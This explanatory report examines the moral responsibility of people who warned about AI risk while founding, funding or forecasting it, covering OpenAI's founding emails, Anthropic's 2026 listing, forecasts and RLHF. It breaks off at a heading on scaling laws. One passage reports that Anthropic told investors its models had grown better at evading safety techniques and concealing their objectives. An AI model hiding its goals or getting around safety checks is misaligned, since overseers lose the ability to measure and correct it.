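# The responsibility of people who warned about advanced AI while building or funding it

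## The people, the companies and what responsibility means

Many of the people who warned earliest that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe later helped to build it. They founded or joined companies, gave money, or wrote books and forecasts that drew others into the field. The catastrophe they feared was often an existential one, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Critics hold them partly responsible for the danger they warned about. Their two main defences are that the technology was coming anyway and that careful people should be the ones to build it.

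Several companies share this problem. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies are frontier labs, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and all three went on training them. *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (Umoh, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman acknowledged that AI could escape human control. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued the same week that labs must slow development of their most powerful models, but the limits he proposed depend on the whole industry acting together.

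### The 2026 listing

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic, which develops advanced AI, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document a US company must submit before it first sells shares to the public. Ortutay reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) that the company listed among the risks to investors the possibility that advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused or weaponized them or let them run with a high degree of autonomy. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19.

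The sale raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share. It was the largest initial public offering in history, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and closed just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026), which also gives revenue of $16.2 billion for the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion for all of 2025. At the next morning's price of $91.24, BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) values the company at $1.2 trillion based on shares outstanding and about $1.7 trillion "fully diluted", which also includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later.

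The warning in the prospectus is weaker evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe than it looks, because companies must by law tell investors what could go wrong, and their lawyers have every reason to list too much. Anthropic's risk factors fill 93 of 335 pages by Ortutay's count. Mills, in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026), put them at 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing. Yet after a close reading, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought that the company had played the danger down, with only brief mentions of existential risk (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Statements that the leaders were not legally required to make are better evidence. Amodei, for example, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan notes in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

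Anthropic is now a public company, but its seven co-founders hold, through a company of their own, a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A trust that Anthropic set up to have no financial interest in the firm can elect a majority of the board, though Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. So the people who spoke about the danger still largely decide what Anthropic does, and they can't easily shift the responsibility to public shareholders.

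### Who the people are

Six groups recur in this history, and many individuals belong to two or three of them.

The earliest warnings came from academics. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener raised the problem of machines that pursue badly chosen objectives, and in 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also belong to this group, and their research on neural networks underlies today's systems. Unlike Wiener and Good, they did most of that work before raising the alarm publicly in 2023, which matters when assigning blame.

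The rationalist community, the network around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong, has discussed AI risk since the 2000s. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, the institute's first stated mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It was one of the first organisations in the field, and only later turned to reducing the risk from AI.

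Effective altruism (EA) is a philanthropic movement that seeks to do the most good with the resources available. Many of its adherents came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), Nolan found that many of Anthropic's early employees came from the movement. Those employees and the founders and staff of the other frontier labs make up a fourth group. Forecasters produce timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach some level of capability. AI Impacts, a research group started in 2014, surveys AI researchers to make such estimates. Funders include the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, who paid for much of the early work, and later Elon Musk and the foundation Open Philanthropy.

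In this report, "safety-minded" refers to anyone in these groups who voiced concern about catastrophic AI risk before or while contributing to AI. The term describes what they said, not whether they made anything safer.

These groups overlap a good deal. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI, so one funder supported both a company building advanced AI and an institute devoted to its dangers. But nobody speaks for all of them. Yudkowsky wants frontier development shut down, and Anthropic's founders do not. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters stood outside Anthropic's headquarters, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that the company is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Anyone who blames or clears "the safety movement" as a whole therefore first has to show why these groups can be judged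 together.

The main dates are these:

- 2010: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind in London. Google buys it in 2014.
- 2015: OpenAI starts up with the support of Musk and Altman.
- 2021: Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, found Anthropic, mainly because they think OpenAI's leadership takes safety too lightly.
- 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT in November, and rival companies hurry out products of their own.
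- 2026: Anthropic lists on Nasdaq. OpenAI plans to follow in 2027.

### What they built, and what could go wrong

All three companies make language models. A language model is a program that takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word fragment) that might come next. Developers train it on enormous amounts of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. If the passage is "the capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, its error on that word is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, the error drops to about 0.11. Reducing that error over trillions of words requires a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning.

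Developers then turn the predictor into an assistant with further training. One important method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes the model more likely to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers have also raised models' capabilities, meaning what they can do rather than how safe or well behaved they are, by scaling, which is training with more computation, data and parameters. A text predictor can raise questions about control because companies now connect models to software tools and let them work for long stretches as "agents".

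Three of the four kinds of harm at issue are misuse, loss of control and economic disruption. Misuse means using a model to hurt others. In its filing, Anthropic mentions malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure, and suggests that misuse in biology could do worse. In a loss of control, a system acts against the wishes of its makers and users, and they cannot stop it. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". (A model is aligned if it does what its makers intend.) In economic disruption, models do work that employers now pay people to do, and the gains may go to a few people. Anthropic itself writes that AI could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries.

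The fourth kind has already occurred. Attackers have used AI in high-profile cyberattacks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and data centres have set off disputes over land, water and electricity.

It matters which of these harms a critic has in mind, because someone who warned of extinction in 2014 did not necessarily foresee phishing emails, and a lab that makes loss of control less likely may do nothing for people whose jobs disappear.

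### Three senses of responsibility

People use "responsible" in at least three ways, and arguments about AI often slide from one to another.

Being responsible for something can mean having caused it. A driver whose brakes fail without warning causes the crash but doesn't deserve blame for it. The second sense is blameworthiness, which requires more than a causal link. The third is a duty to act now, which can fall on someone who caused nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) uses the example of a person who sees a stranger drowning and has a responsibility to attempt a rescue.

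In the AI case too, a person can be responsible in one sense but not in another. A forecaster whose early predictions excited investors may have helped to cause the race between companies, and still deserve no blame for it. An engineer who joined a lab last month has caused very little, but may have a strong duty to speak up because they can see things that outsiders can't. All three senses are relevant to a founder who still runs a lab, and clearing that founder of blame for their actions in 2021 would not excuse them from any responsibility they have in 2027.

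### Four tests for blame

According to the same encyclopedia entry, most philosophical accounts of responsibility share three conditions: a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to choose. A person who meets these conditions is answerable for an act, but the act may not have been wrong. A surgeon causes a wound, foresees it and could have refrained, yet we don't blame the surgeon. To judge whether an act was wrong, we therefore need a fourth test that considers the person's reasons for it.

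**Contribution** is whether, and how much, the person helped bring the outcome about. One measure is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the person acted otherwise. On this measure, a person caused little harm if someone else would have done the same work, which is called the replaceability argument. But a getaway driver who took a job that five other drivers wanted still took part in a robbery, even though refusing would have changed almost nothing. People disagree about whether small impact reduces blame or only reduces harm. They also disagree about how to divide blame among many contributors, which philosophers call the problem of many hands.

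**Foresight.** A person who could not have known that an act would lead to harm has an excuse. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, philosophers disagree about whether blame requires the agent to realise that the act is wrong all things considered, or only to be capable of noticing what makes it wrong. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes a programmer who released an early computer worm, a piece of code that copies itself, as an experiment. It spread much faster than the programmer expected. Failing to foresee this was perhaps an excuse at the time, but it would not be one now.

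Safety-minded people seem to meet this test because they published the warnings, but foreseeing a danger is different from foreseeing one's own part in it. When the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives", a colleague who remained there estimated the odds of human extinction from AI at above 10%, as Semafor reported in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Neither could claim ignorance of the danger. A philosopher who wrote in 2014 that superintelligent machines might kill everyone also knew about the risk, but may not have foreseen that readers would take the book as a reason to start a company.

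**Alternatives.** We tend to excuse people who had no real choice. Nobody forced anyone to found a frontier lab, and most founders could have done academic research or worked on regulation instead. Commercial pressure isn't coercion, though it limits what a company can do alone and still compete. Employees can leave, or stay and try to change the institution from inside, a choice the economist Albert Hirschman called "exit" versus "voice". Umoh adds that the longer someone takes part in a system they later call dangerous, the harder it becomes to tell whether they are dissenting or absolving themselves.

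A person who contributed knowingly and freely may still have a **justification**, meaning a good enough reason for doing so. One kind of reason offered in this debate is benefit. Anthropic argues, on its web page for prospective shareholders, that AI "if managed well" could speed up science and bring cures for major diseases within reach. The other is harm reduction, the claim that a careful builder reduces the total danger. Anthropic calls its version a "race to the top", in which it competes at the frontier so that rivals copy its safety practices. Harm reduction matters more as a justification, because someone who thinks extinction is fairly likely needs more than the prospect of new cures to justify contributing.

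### Why it can be wrong to impose a risk

People ordinarily blame others for risking serious harm even when the harm doesn't happen, so there may already be something to blame people for even though AI has not wiped out humanity. According to a reviewer at Jotwell, the legal philosopher John Oberdiek thinks it makes sense to say that a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anybody did wrong. A pedestrian whom the car narrowly missed could truthfully tell the driver, "your act wronged me."

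Explaining why is harder. Smith (2024) observes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* that many philosophers accept that we have a right that others not subject us to a risk of harm. But this right is difficult to state. Someone who makes toast very slightly increases the neighbours' risk of dying in a fire, and if the neighbours had an absolute right against that, almost any ordinary activity would violate someone's rights. Maheshwari (2021) argues in *On the harm of imposing risk of harm* that being at risk is itself a harm only in a narrow range of cases, so that isn't a sufficient explanation either.

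Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two solutions to the problem of paralysis. One sets a threshold below which a risk violates nobody's rights. The other treats the right as less than absolute, so people may sometimes impose a risk but then owe something, such as compensation, to those they expose. Neither does much to justify the work of a lab whose leaders believe their own estimates. A 10% chance of extinction is above any threshold that would also forbid drunk driving. Extinction would leave no one to compensate, and even for smaller disasters, Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover the losses.

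The labs' defenders have a stronger case if they argue from expected harm instead of rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) sets out the standard technical measure, which multiplies the probability of an event by its severity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected toll is 800 million deaths. If a careful company enters the field and lowers the chance to 9%, it saves 80 million lives in expectation, and its founders deserve praise even though they helped to build a dangerous technology. If its entry speeds up the race and raises the chance to 11%, they deserve as much blame. The judgment therefore depends on whether the company raises or lowers the risk, and nobody can measure that effect well.

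*Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, points out that maximizing expected value makes no moral distinction between exposing oneself to a serious danger for some gain and exposing somebody else to it. Most people think the difference matters, largely because of consent. The buyers of Anthropic's shares received a written warning and could decline. Everyone else faces the same danger without having been asked, an objection that Direct Message News raised in *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). A builder might reply that those people are already in danger from other builders and would want someone careful involved. That reply is reasonable only if the other builders would have gone ahead anyway and the newcomer really is more careful.

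## How warnings and forecasts drew founders and investors

Anyone who warns that a machine might end human history is also claiming that such a machine is possible and would be extremely powerful. Some people who accept this conclude that nobody should build it. Others conclude that it matters enormously who builds it, and a few of them have the money or skill to try. If they also believe that nobody can stop the technology, they may see starting a company as the responsible thing to do. The new company then frightens other people, who may start their own for the same reason.

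OpenAI's founding follows this pattern closely, and we can trace it step by step in emails that came out in court. Five years earlier, people who worried about AI had helped DeepMind mostly by introducing it to an investor.

### DeepMind's first investor

According to *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a book about Demis Hassabis and DeepMind, Hassabis met his co-founder Shane Legg at a lecture on AI safety. When the two went to America to raise money, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference about machines that might overtake human intelligence. In Mallaby's account, as retold in *Book Review: The Infinity Machine* from the newsletter Millicosm, Legg then introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky introduced them both to Peter Thiel, who became an investor in DeepMind.

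Good evidence links Yudkowsky's circle to DeepMind's first money, but the link is modest. LessWrong's *Book review* of the same book notes that Thiel liked the deal in 2010 partly because it was so contrarian. By late 2012 he would invest no more, because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. The introduction therefore mattered most during the short period when few investors took general-purpose AI seriously. DeepMind kept struggling for funds and sold itself to Google in 2014.

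### From *Superintelligence* to OpenAI

In 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*. He argued that people might be unable to control a machine much cleverer than they are, and that the first project to build one could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Readers could easily take the second claim as a reason to hurry, even though the first is a reason to hold back. Elon Musk recommended the book that August and suggested that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, praised it in a blog post early in 2015.

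By then Musk feared one rival in particular, Google. His complaint against OpenAI, which appears in legalpdf's *Musk: OpenAI Betrayed the Promise of Safe AI*, describes an unsuccessful attempt to stop Google from buying DeepMind, though this is his own account and it suits his case. Fortune (2026) reported that at the trial in April 2026 Musk traced OpenAI's origins to a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013, two years before OpenAI, so it can hardly be the whole explanation.

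Mallaby writes that DeepMind arranged a secret meeting of philosophers and technologists in 2015 to give some substance to Google's promise of an AI oversight board. Hassabis wanted one project to lead the field and hoped to keep potential rivals on its side, so he gave Musk the honour of hosting the meeting at Musk's headquarters. Musk listened to the presentations but later founded a competitor.

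Altman explained his reasoning in an email to Musk on May 25, 2015, which is reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of the court documents on LessWrong. He wrote that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He then proposed that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world. The email moves within a few sentences from the danger of AI to a plan for building it, and that step depends on the belief that nobody can stop the technology.

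A month later Altman sent a fuller plan. The lab would try to create the first general AI, and safety would be "a first-class requirement". Five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide how to use the technology when it wasn't obvious what would be good for the world. Musk replied, "Agree on all". In November Musk told Altman that if AI really was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, "action should follow belief", according to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. Musk was willing to take time away from SpaceX and Tesla. He suggested the name "Freemind" to contrast with DeepMind, which he thought wanted one system to rule everything.

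Fear of DeepMind also helped OpenAI with hiring. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He reported that the recruits felt DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. Musk had already insisted that OpenAI announce a $1 billion commitment, arguing that $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. Two months after the launch, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and told his colleagues to pay whatever it took to get the best people.

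OpenAI's founders soon had the same fear about each other. In September 2017 two of them, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk that they shared his worry that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) They said OpenAI should therefore not adopt a structure in which Musk could become a dictator.

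The founders wrote these emails in private, before anyone was blaming them, so the emails are better evidence than anything they have said since. But Altman was asking for help from a rich man who feared Google, so he would naturally have emphasized Google. The emails therefore show which argument persuaded Musk, but are less certain evidence of what motivated Altman.

Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* describes the result as two camps that disagree about speed but share their assumptions. In the chapter "Gods and Demons" (Hao 2025), both those who fear AGI and those who want it sooner treat it as close to inevitable, and both claim the moral authority to control it themselves. Hao also shows that the warnings still led people to join AI labs years later. Online forums for effective altruists and people worried about AI encouraged readers to work at the big labs, especially those that seemed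 to need watching. After 2020, the growing movement supplied staff to Anthropic and replenished OpenAI's safety staff.

### Altman's credit to Yudkowsky

On February 3, 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had in his opinion "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when the idea was far outside respectable opinion, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman added that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) suggests that Altman may have been taunting him. Yudkowsky had said on a podcast that he cried alone late at night after OpenAI was created.

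Critics of the safety movement often quote Altman's remark about Yudkowsky, but some parts of it deserve more weight than others. Mallaby's account supports what Altman says about DeepMind, and Altman is a good witness to what made him interested in AGI. The claim about OpenAI is harder to check, because Altman and Musk's 2015 emails dwell on Google and DeepMind. Yudkowsky's influence may have reached them through Bostrom, who drew on his work. No one can measure whether Yudkowsky did "more than anyone else", and the claim is hard to believe of a writer when others invented the methods that the labs use. Altman also had something to gain, because Yudkowsky was publicly accusing the labs of endangering everyone and the post shifted some of the responsibility back to him.

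### What they foresaw

On October 27, 2013, Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, met Yudkowsky to argue about how to make AI safe. MIRI (2014) lists the others present: Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Yudkowsky's institute; Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell; and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science. The edited transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, is 62 pages long.

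Much of the discussion between Yudkowsky and Amodei concerned whether a catastrophe was likely at all. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that makes people happy, at first only by making them smile. Its programmers see it produce happiness thousands of times and trust it. Once it is powerful enough to make smiling faces directly, it covers the universe with them. Amodei thought this AI was very strangely designed, and wondered whether a system with such a brittle goal could be capable enough to do much harm. He suggested that many potentially world-ending AIs would make some crippling mistake first, and he expected that people could inspect a system's internal state and notice a dangerous plan. Yudkowsky agreed that the problem would be much easier if AI turned out to be easy to inspect, and Amodei called that question the "linchpin" of their disagreement.

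Scott Alexander, a blogger prominent in the rationalist community, uses this meeting in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) to answer people who think the labs' warnings are marketing. He points out that Amodei was discussing superintelligence before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and while he had no job in technology. That is a fair reply to the charge of marketing, but it doesn't establish that Amodei thought the danger was large in 2013, since he spent a good part of the meeting arguing against Yudkowsky's version of it.

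The transcript also shows that the participants knew safety work could make things worse. Muehlhauser said they disagreed partly about secrecy, because knowledge of how to build a friendly AI would also help people build an unfriendly one. Amodei recalled Yudkowsky saying that even efforts to make science more honest might do harm by speeding up AI and leaving less time to make it safe. No one mentioned the possibility of a race between labs that each considered itself the careful one.

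They also discussed whether governments would listen. Karnofsky expected serious cooperation once people recognised a technology as dangerous. Amodei mentioned that DARPA, the US military's research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology over safety concerns. Yudkowsky doubted that politicians could understand the problem, and thought they would more readily pay for AI to fight terrorists. He brought up the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1939 got Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt about nuclear chain reactions. That precedent is awkward because the American government eventually responded by building the bomb. Less than two years after the conversation, Altman proposed a Manhattan Project for AI.

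In January 2016, within a month of OpenAI's launch, a correspondent whose name the court removed told Musk by email that giving AI away would not solve the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the email to the other founders. Sutskever answered that it would make sense to be less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped to attract recruits. That April, Musk asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for an early supercomputer. Musk wrote that the aim was to develop safe AGI while "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions".

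By 2017 people inside OpenAI were talking about a race between AI labs. Amodei, who now worked on safety there, told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that July that he feared an arms race in which labs would neglect safety. He hoped to get them to cooperate. The same year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley gave executives a presentation on how to avert a "catastrophic" arms race. He suggested that OpenAI might assemble a coalition of labs that would eventually coordinate with an international body modelled on NATO. Hedley told the *New Yorker*, in an account Alexander quotes, that Brockman could not see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors and kept asking how to raise more money and win.

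This is one person's memory of a meeting years earlier, and Brockman's own writing gives a different impression. Mallaby quotes a 2018 email in which Brockman told Musk that OpenAI should put more effort into safety, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." Brockman said they were not willing to destroy the world in a close race. Even on this more favourable reading, OpenAI's leaders saw the race coming and carried on competing. Hassabis saw it too, which is why he wanted a single project, which would be his own. Amodei had publicly warned of an arms race nearly four years before he and his colleagues founded another competitor in 2021. None of the three companies can claim that its leaders did not see the danger of competition, so they need to justify competing despite it.

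### How a forecast can bring about what it predicts

The warnings so far have been about whether advanced AI is possible and dangerous. Forecasts add a date that investors can plan around.

The sociologist Robert Merton described the general effect in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He imagined a sound bank whose depositors hear a false rumour that it is about to fail. They rush to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals cause the bank to fail.

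Forecasts about technology can have a similar effect over years. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on a computer chip had been doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. Ten doublings would take a chip from about 64 components to about 65,000. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years, and the industry roughly kept to that pace, known as Moore's law, for decades. Companies came to treat it as a schedule. Trade groups published roadmaps showing which tools and materials the next generation of chips would need and when. Equipment makers worked to those dates because they expected chipmakers to, and a chipmaker that planned for slower progress could expect to lose to one that hadn't.

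Harro van Lente and other sociologists who study expectations describe how a promise becomes a requirement. At first someone says that a technology could exist. Once enough people accept this, a company that ignores it has to explain why, and people put money and careers into developing it. But a forecast can only speed up something that is already possible. Industry roadmaps could not overcome the physical limits on shrinking transistors, and progress slowed in the 2010s even though the whole industry wanted it to continue.

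A forecast could change an investor's mind by raising their estimate of an AI project's chance of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project costs $1 billion and will be worth $20 billion if it succeeds. An investor who gives it a 3% chance expects to get back $600 million and declines. If a persuasive forecast raises that estimate to 10%, the expected return becomes $2 billion and the investor funds the project. A warning that success might kill everyone need not change this decision if the investor thinks others will build the AI anyway, because declining would then mean giving up the profit while facing the same danger.

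A warning can also prevent the disaster it predicts by leading people to take precautions. The same forecast could lead an investor to fund a lab and a legislator to draft a bill, and its overall effect depends on which response has more influence.

### Four forecasts and the money around them

Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) includes this feedback in its model. Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wanted to estimate when AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra estimated the amount of computation, *C*, that training such an AI might take by using comparisons with biology (the "anchors"), such as the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. If *p* is the price of a unit of computation and *S* is the most anyone will spend on one training run, training becomes affordable when *S*/*p*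 reaches *C*.

The computation needed (*C*) and its price (*p*) depend a good deal on physics and engineering, but spending (*S*) depends on what investors believe, and a forecast can change that. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, it takes a little over eight years to fall tenfold. Investors who decide to spend ten times as much therefore bring forward the date when the computation becomes affordable by the same eight years. People in the field certainly read and argued about Cotra's report, but it has not been established that the report drew money into the labs. Her median estimate was around 2050, which she later moved to about 2040, and neither date would make most investors hurry.

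The link between forecasts and investment is clear in Leopold Aschenbrenner's case. OpenAI fired him from its safety staff in April 2024, and two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. He extrapolated from the growth in computation and the improvement in algorithms to argue that AGI by 2027 was quite plausible. He urged the labs to tighten their security and expected the US government to take charge of AGI development. He then started an investment fund with the same name. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it managed more than $1.5 billion by August 2025. Its backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross.

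A forecast led to a fund, and investors supplied the money, but it is less clear how much the fund speeds up AI. When it buys existing shares in a chipmaker or a power company, the money goes to the seller, not the company. Heavy buying can raise the share price and make it easier for the company to raise new money later, but nobody has shown how large that effect is for one fund in a very large market. The essays may have had more effect by influencing other investors, but that is even harder to trace.

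*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how a fictional American company uses AI agents to automate its own research and races a Chinese rival. Its five authors included Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI the year before, and Alexander. The story has two endings, one in which the AIs kill everyone and one in which the company slows down in time. US Vice President JD Vance said the following month that he had read it, so it reached at least one person with the power to act on it. There is much less evidence about its effect on investment. Critics suggest that a vivid story about the first company to automate research makes other companies want to be first. That is possible, but the labs were already trying to automate research.

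The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in November 2026. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that all the contributing forecasters now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. This doesn't show that *AI 2027* caused the acceleration, because a forecast would look accurate afterwards whether it correctly described the process or helped to cause it.

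Mechanize was different because the forecasters themselves became builders. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett had all worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in computing power and AI capabilities and received much of its funding from Open Philanthropy. In April 2025 they announced Mechanize, whose stated goal was to automate the entire economy. The company builds simulated workplaces in which AI agents can practise office jobs. Its backers included Friedman, Gross and Patrick Collison, who had also invested in Aschenbrenner's fund.

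Many people worried about AI were angry that research they had thought served safety had trained the three founders of such a company. The movement of people and expertise is documented in this case. But it's a poor example of people building what they had warned against, because the founders had generally expected AI to progress more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted and regarded full automation as a good thing. The question of responsibility applies better to Epoch's donors, who paid for research that anyone could use for any purpose.

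### The case for publishing forecasts anyway

Forecasters reply that governments and the public cannot prepare for what nobody predicts. A law can take years to write and pass. If AI is going to replace a large share of office work in 2028, a government that first hears of it that year has no good options left. Forecasters who kept quiet to avoid exciting investors would also be withholding the news mainly from people outside the AI companies, since the companies can see how their unreleased models perform and make their own forecasts.

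This is a strong reason to publish, and it applies best to Cotra's report and *AI 2027*, which aimed to inform people who might prepare. It applies less to a forecaster who then manages money based on the forecast, because governments could be warned without the fund. Aschenbrenner could answer that testing his views against the market through a fund makes him more careful about them, though it also gives him a stake in having them widely believed.

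Investors can also act on a forecast much faster than governments can, because one investor can decide in an afternoon, while a legislature has to reach agreement. In June 2015 Altman and Musk were discussing a public letter on regulation as well as their new lab. Altman wrote that the right plan was to wait for the lab "to get going" and then release the letter.

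## What safety-minded researchers contributed to language models

Books and forecasts persuaded people to start AI companies, and safety-minded researchers at OpenAI did a good deal of the technical work between 2017 and 2022. They developed the training method that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and they measured how much models improve with greater size, more training data and more computing power. They also helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that ChatGPT was developed from. Several of these researchers later founded Anthropic.

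### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to earn more. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the rule that assigns the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot scrambling an egg. A simple rule for that task may reward behaviour that meets the rule but isn't what people want. The researchers linked this difficulty to warnings, including Bostrom's, that an AI's objectives might not match our values. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei were then at OpenAI. Three of the other four authors worked at DeepMind, including its co-founder Shane Legg.

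Their method, RLHF, replaces the hand-written rule with a learned one. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The program in training, which researchers call the policy, acts in a game or simulation. Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes it towards behaviour that a second network, the reward model, scores highly.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of this behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one.
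3. The reward model adjusts itself so that its scores agree with the person's choices.

If the reward model gives two clips the scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability e^*r*₁ / (e^*r*₁ + e^*r*₂). With scores of 2 and 1, that is about 73%. The error is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, if the person picks the first clip, and about 1.31 if they pick the second, in which case training changes the scores much more. Chess ratings similarly convert a difference in points into a chance of winning.

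The contractors who made the comparisons needed no expertise and took three to five seconds over each one. The program learned most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks from between 15 minutes and five hours of feedback. It learned to make a simulated robot do a backflip, for which nobody had a good formula, from about an hour of feedback.

None of this involved language, but Christiano wanted to try it on language models straight away. Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher who specialised in them, helped him build a prototype in mid-2017, but it didn't look promising enough to continue. The safety researchers had their own reason to want better language models. Amodei, Christiano's manager, told Karen Hao in 2019 that the team wanted a model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values.

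### GPT-2 and the staged release

Radford's first GPT, in 2018, had about 117 million parameters and attracted little attention. According to Hao's *Empire of AI*, Radford then worked with Amodei, gathering a larger and more varied set of texts while Amodei and other safety researchers trained progressively larger models. The result was GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters. Radford was the first author of the GPT-2 paper, and the five others included Amodei and Ilya Sutskever.

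OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only a small version, with 124 million parameters. It released a 355-million-parameter version in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explained that OpenAI feared people would use the larger models to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse. During the nine-month delay, OpenAI watched online forums and found some talk of misuse but almost no sign of anyone carrying it out.

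The delay had some influence on other developers. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington also released their GROVER model in stages, and the company Hugging Face held back some of its models. But OpenAI had delayed the use of one model after telling the whole field how it worked and that bigger models wrote better, and outsiders could copy it. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, reproduced GPT-2 and decided not to publish his version after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy would no longer work, since motivated people could replicate the results.

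### The scaling laws

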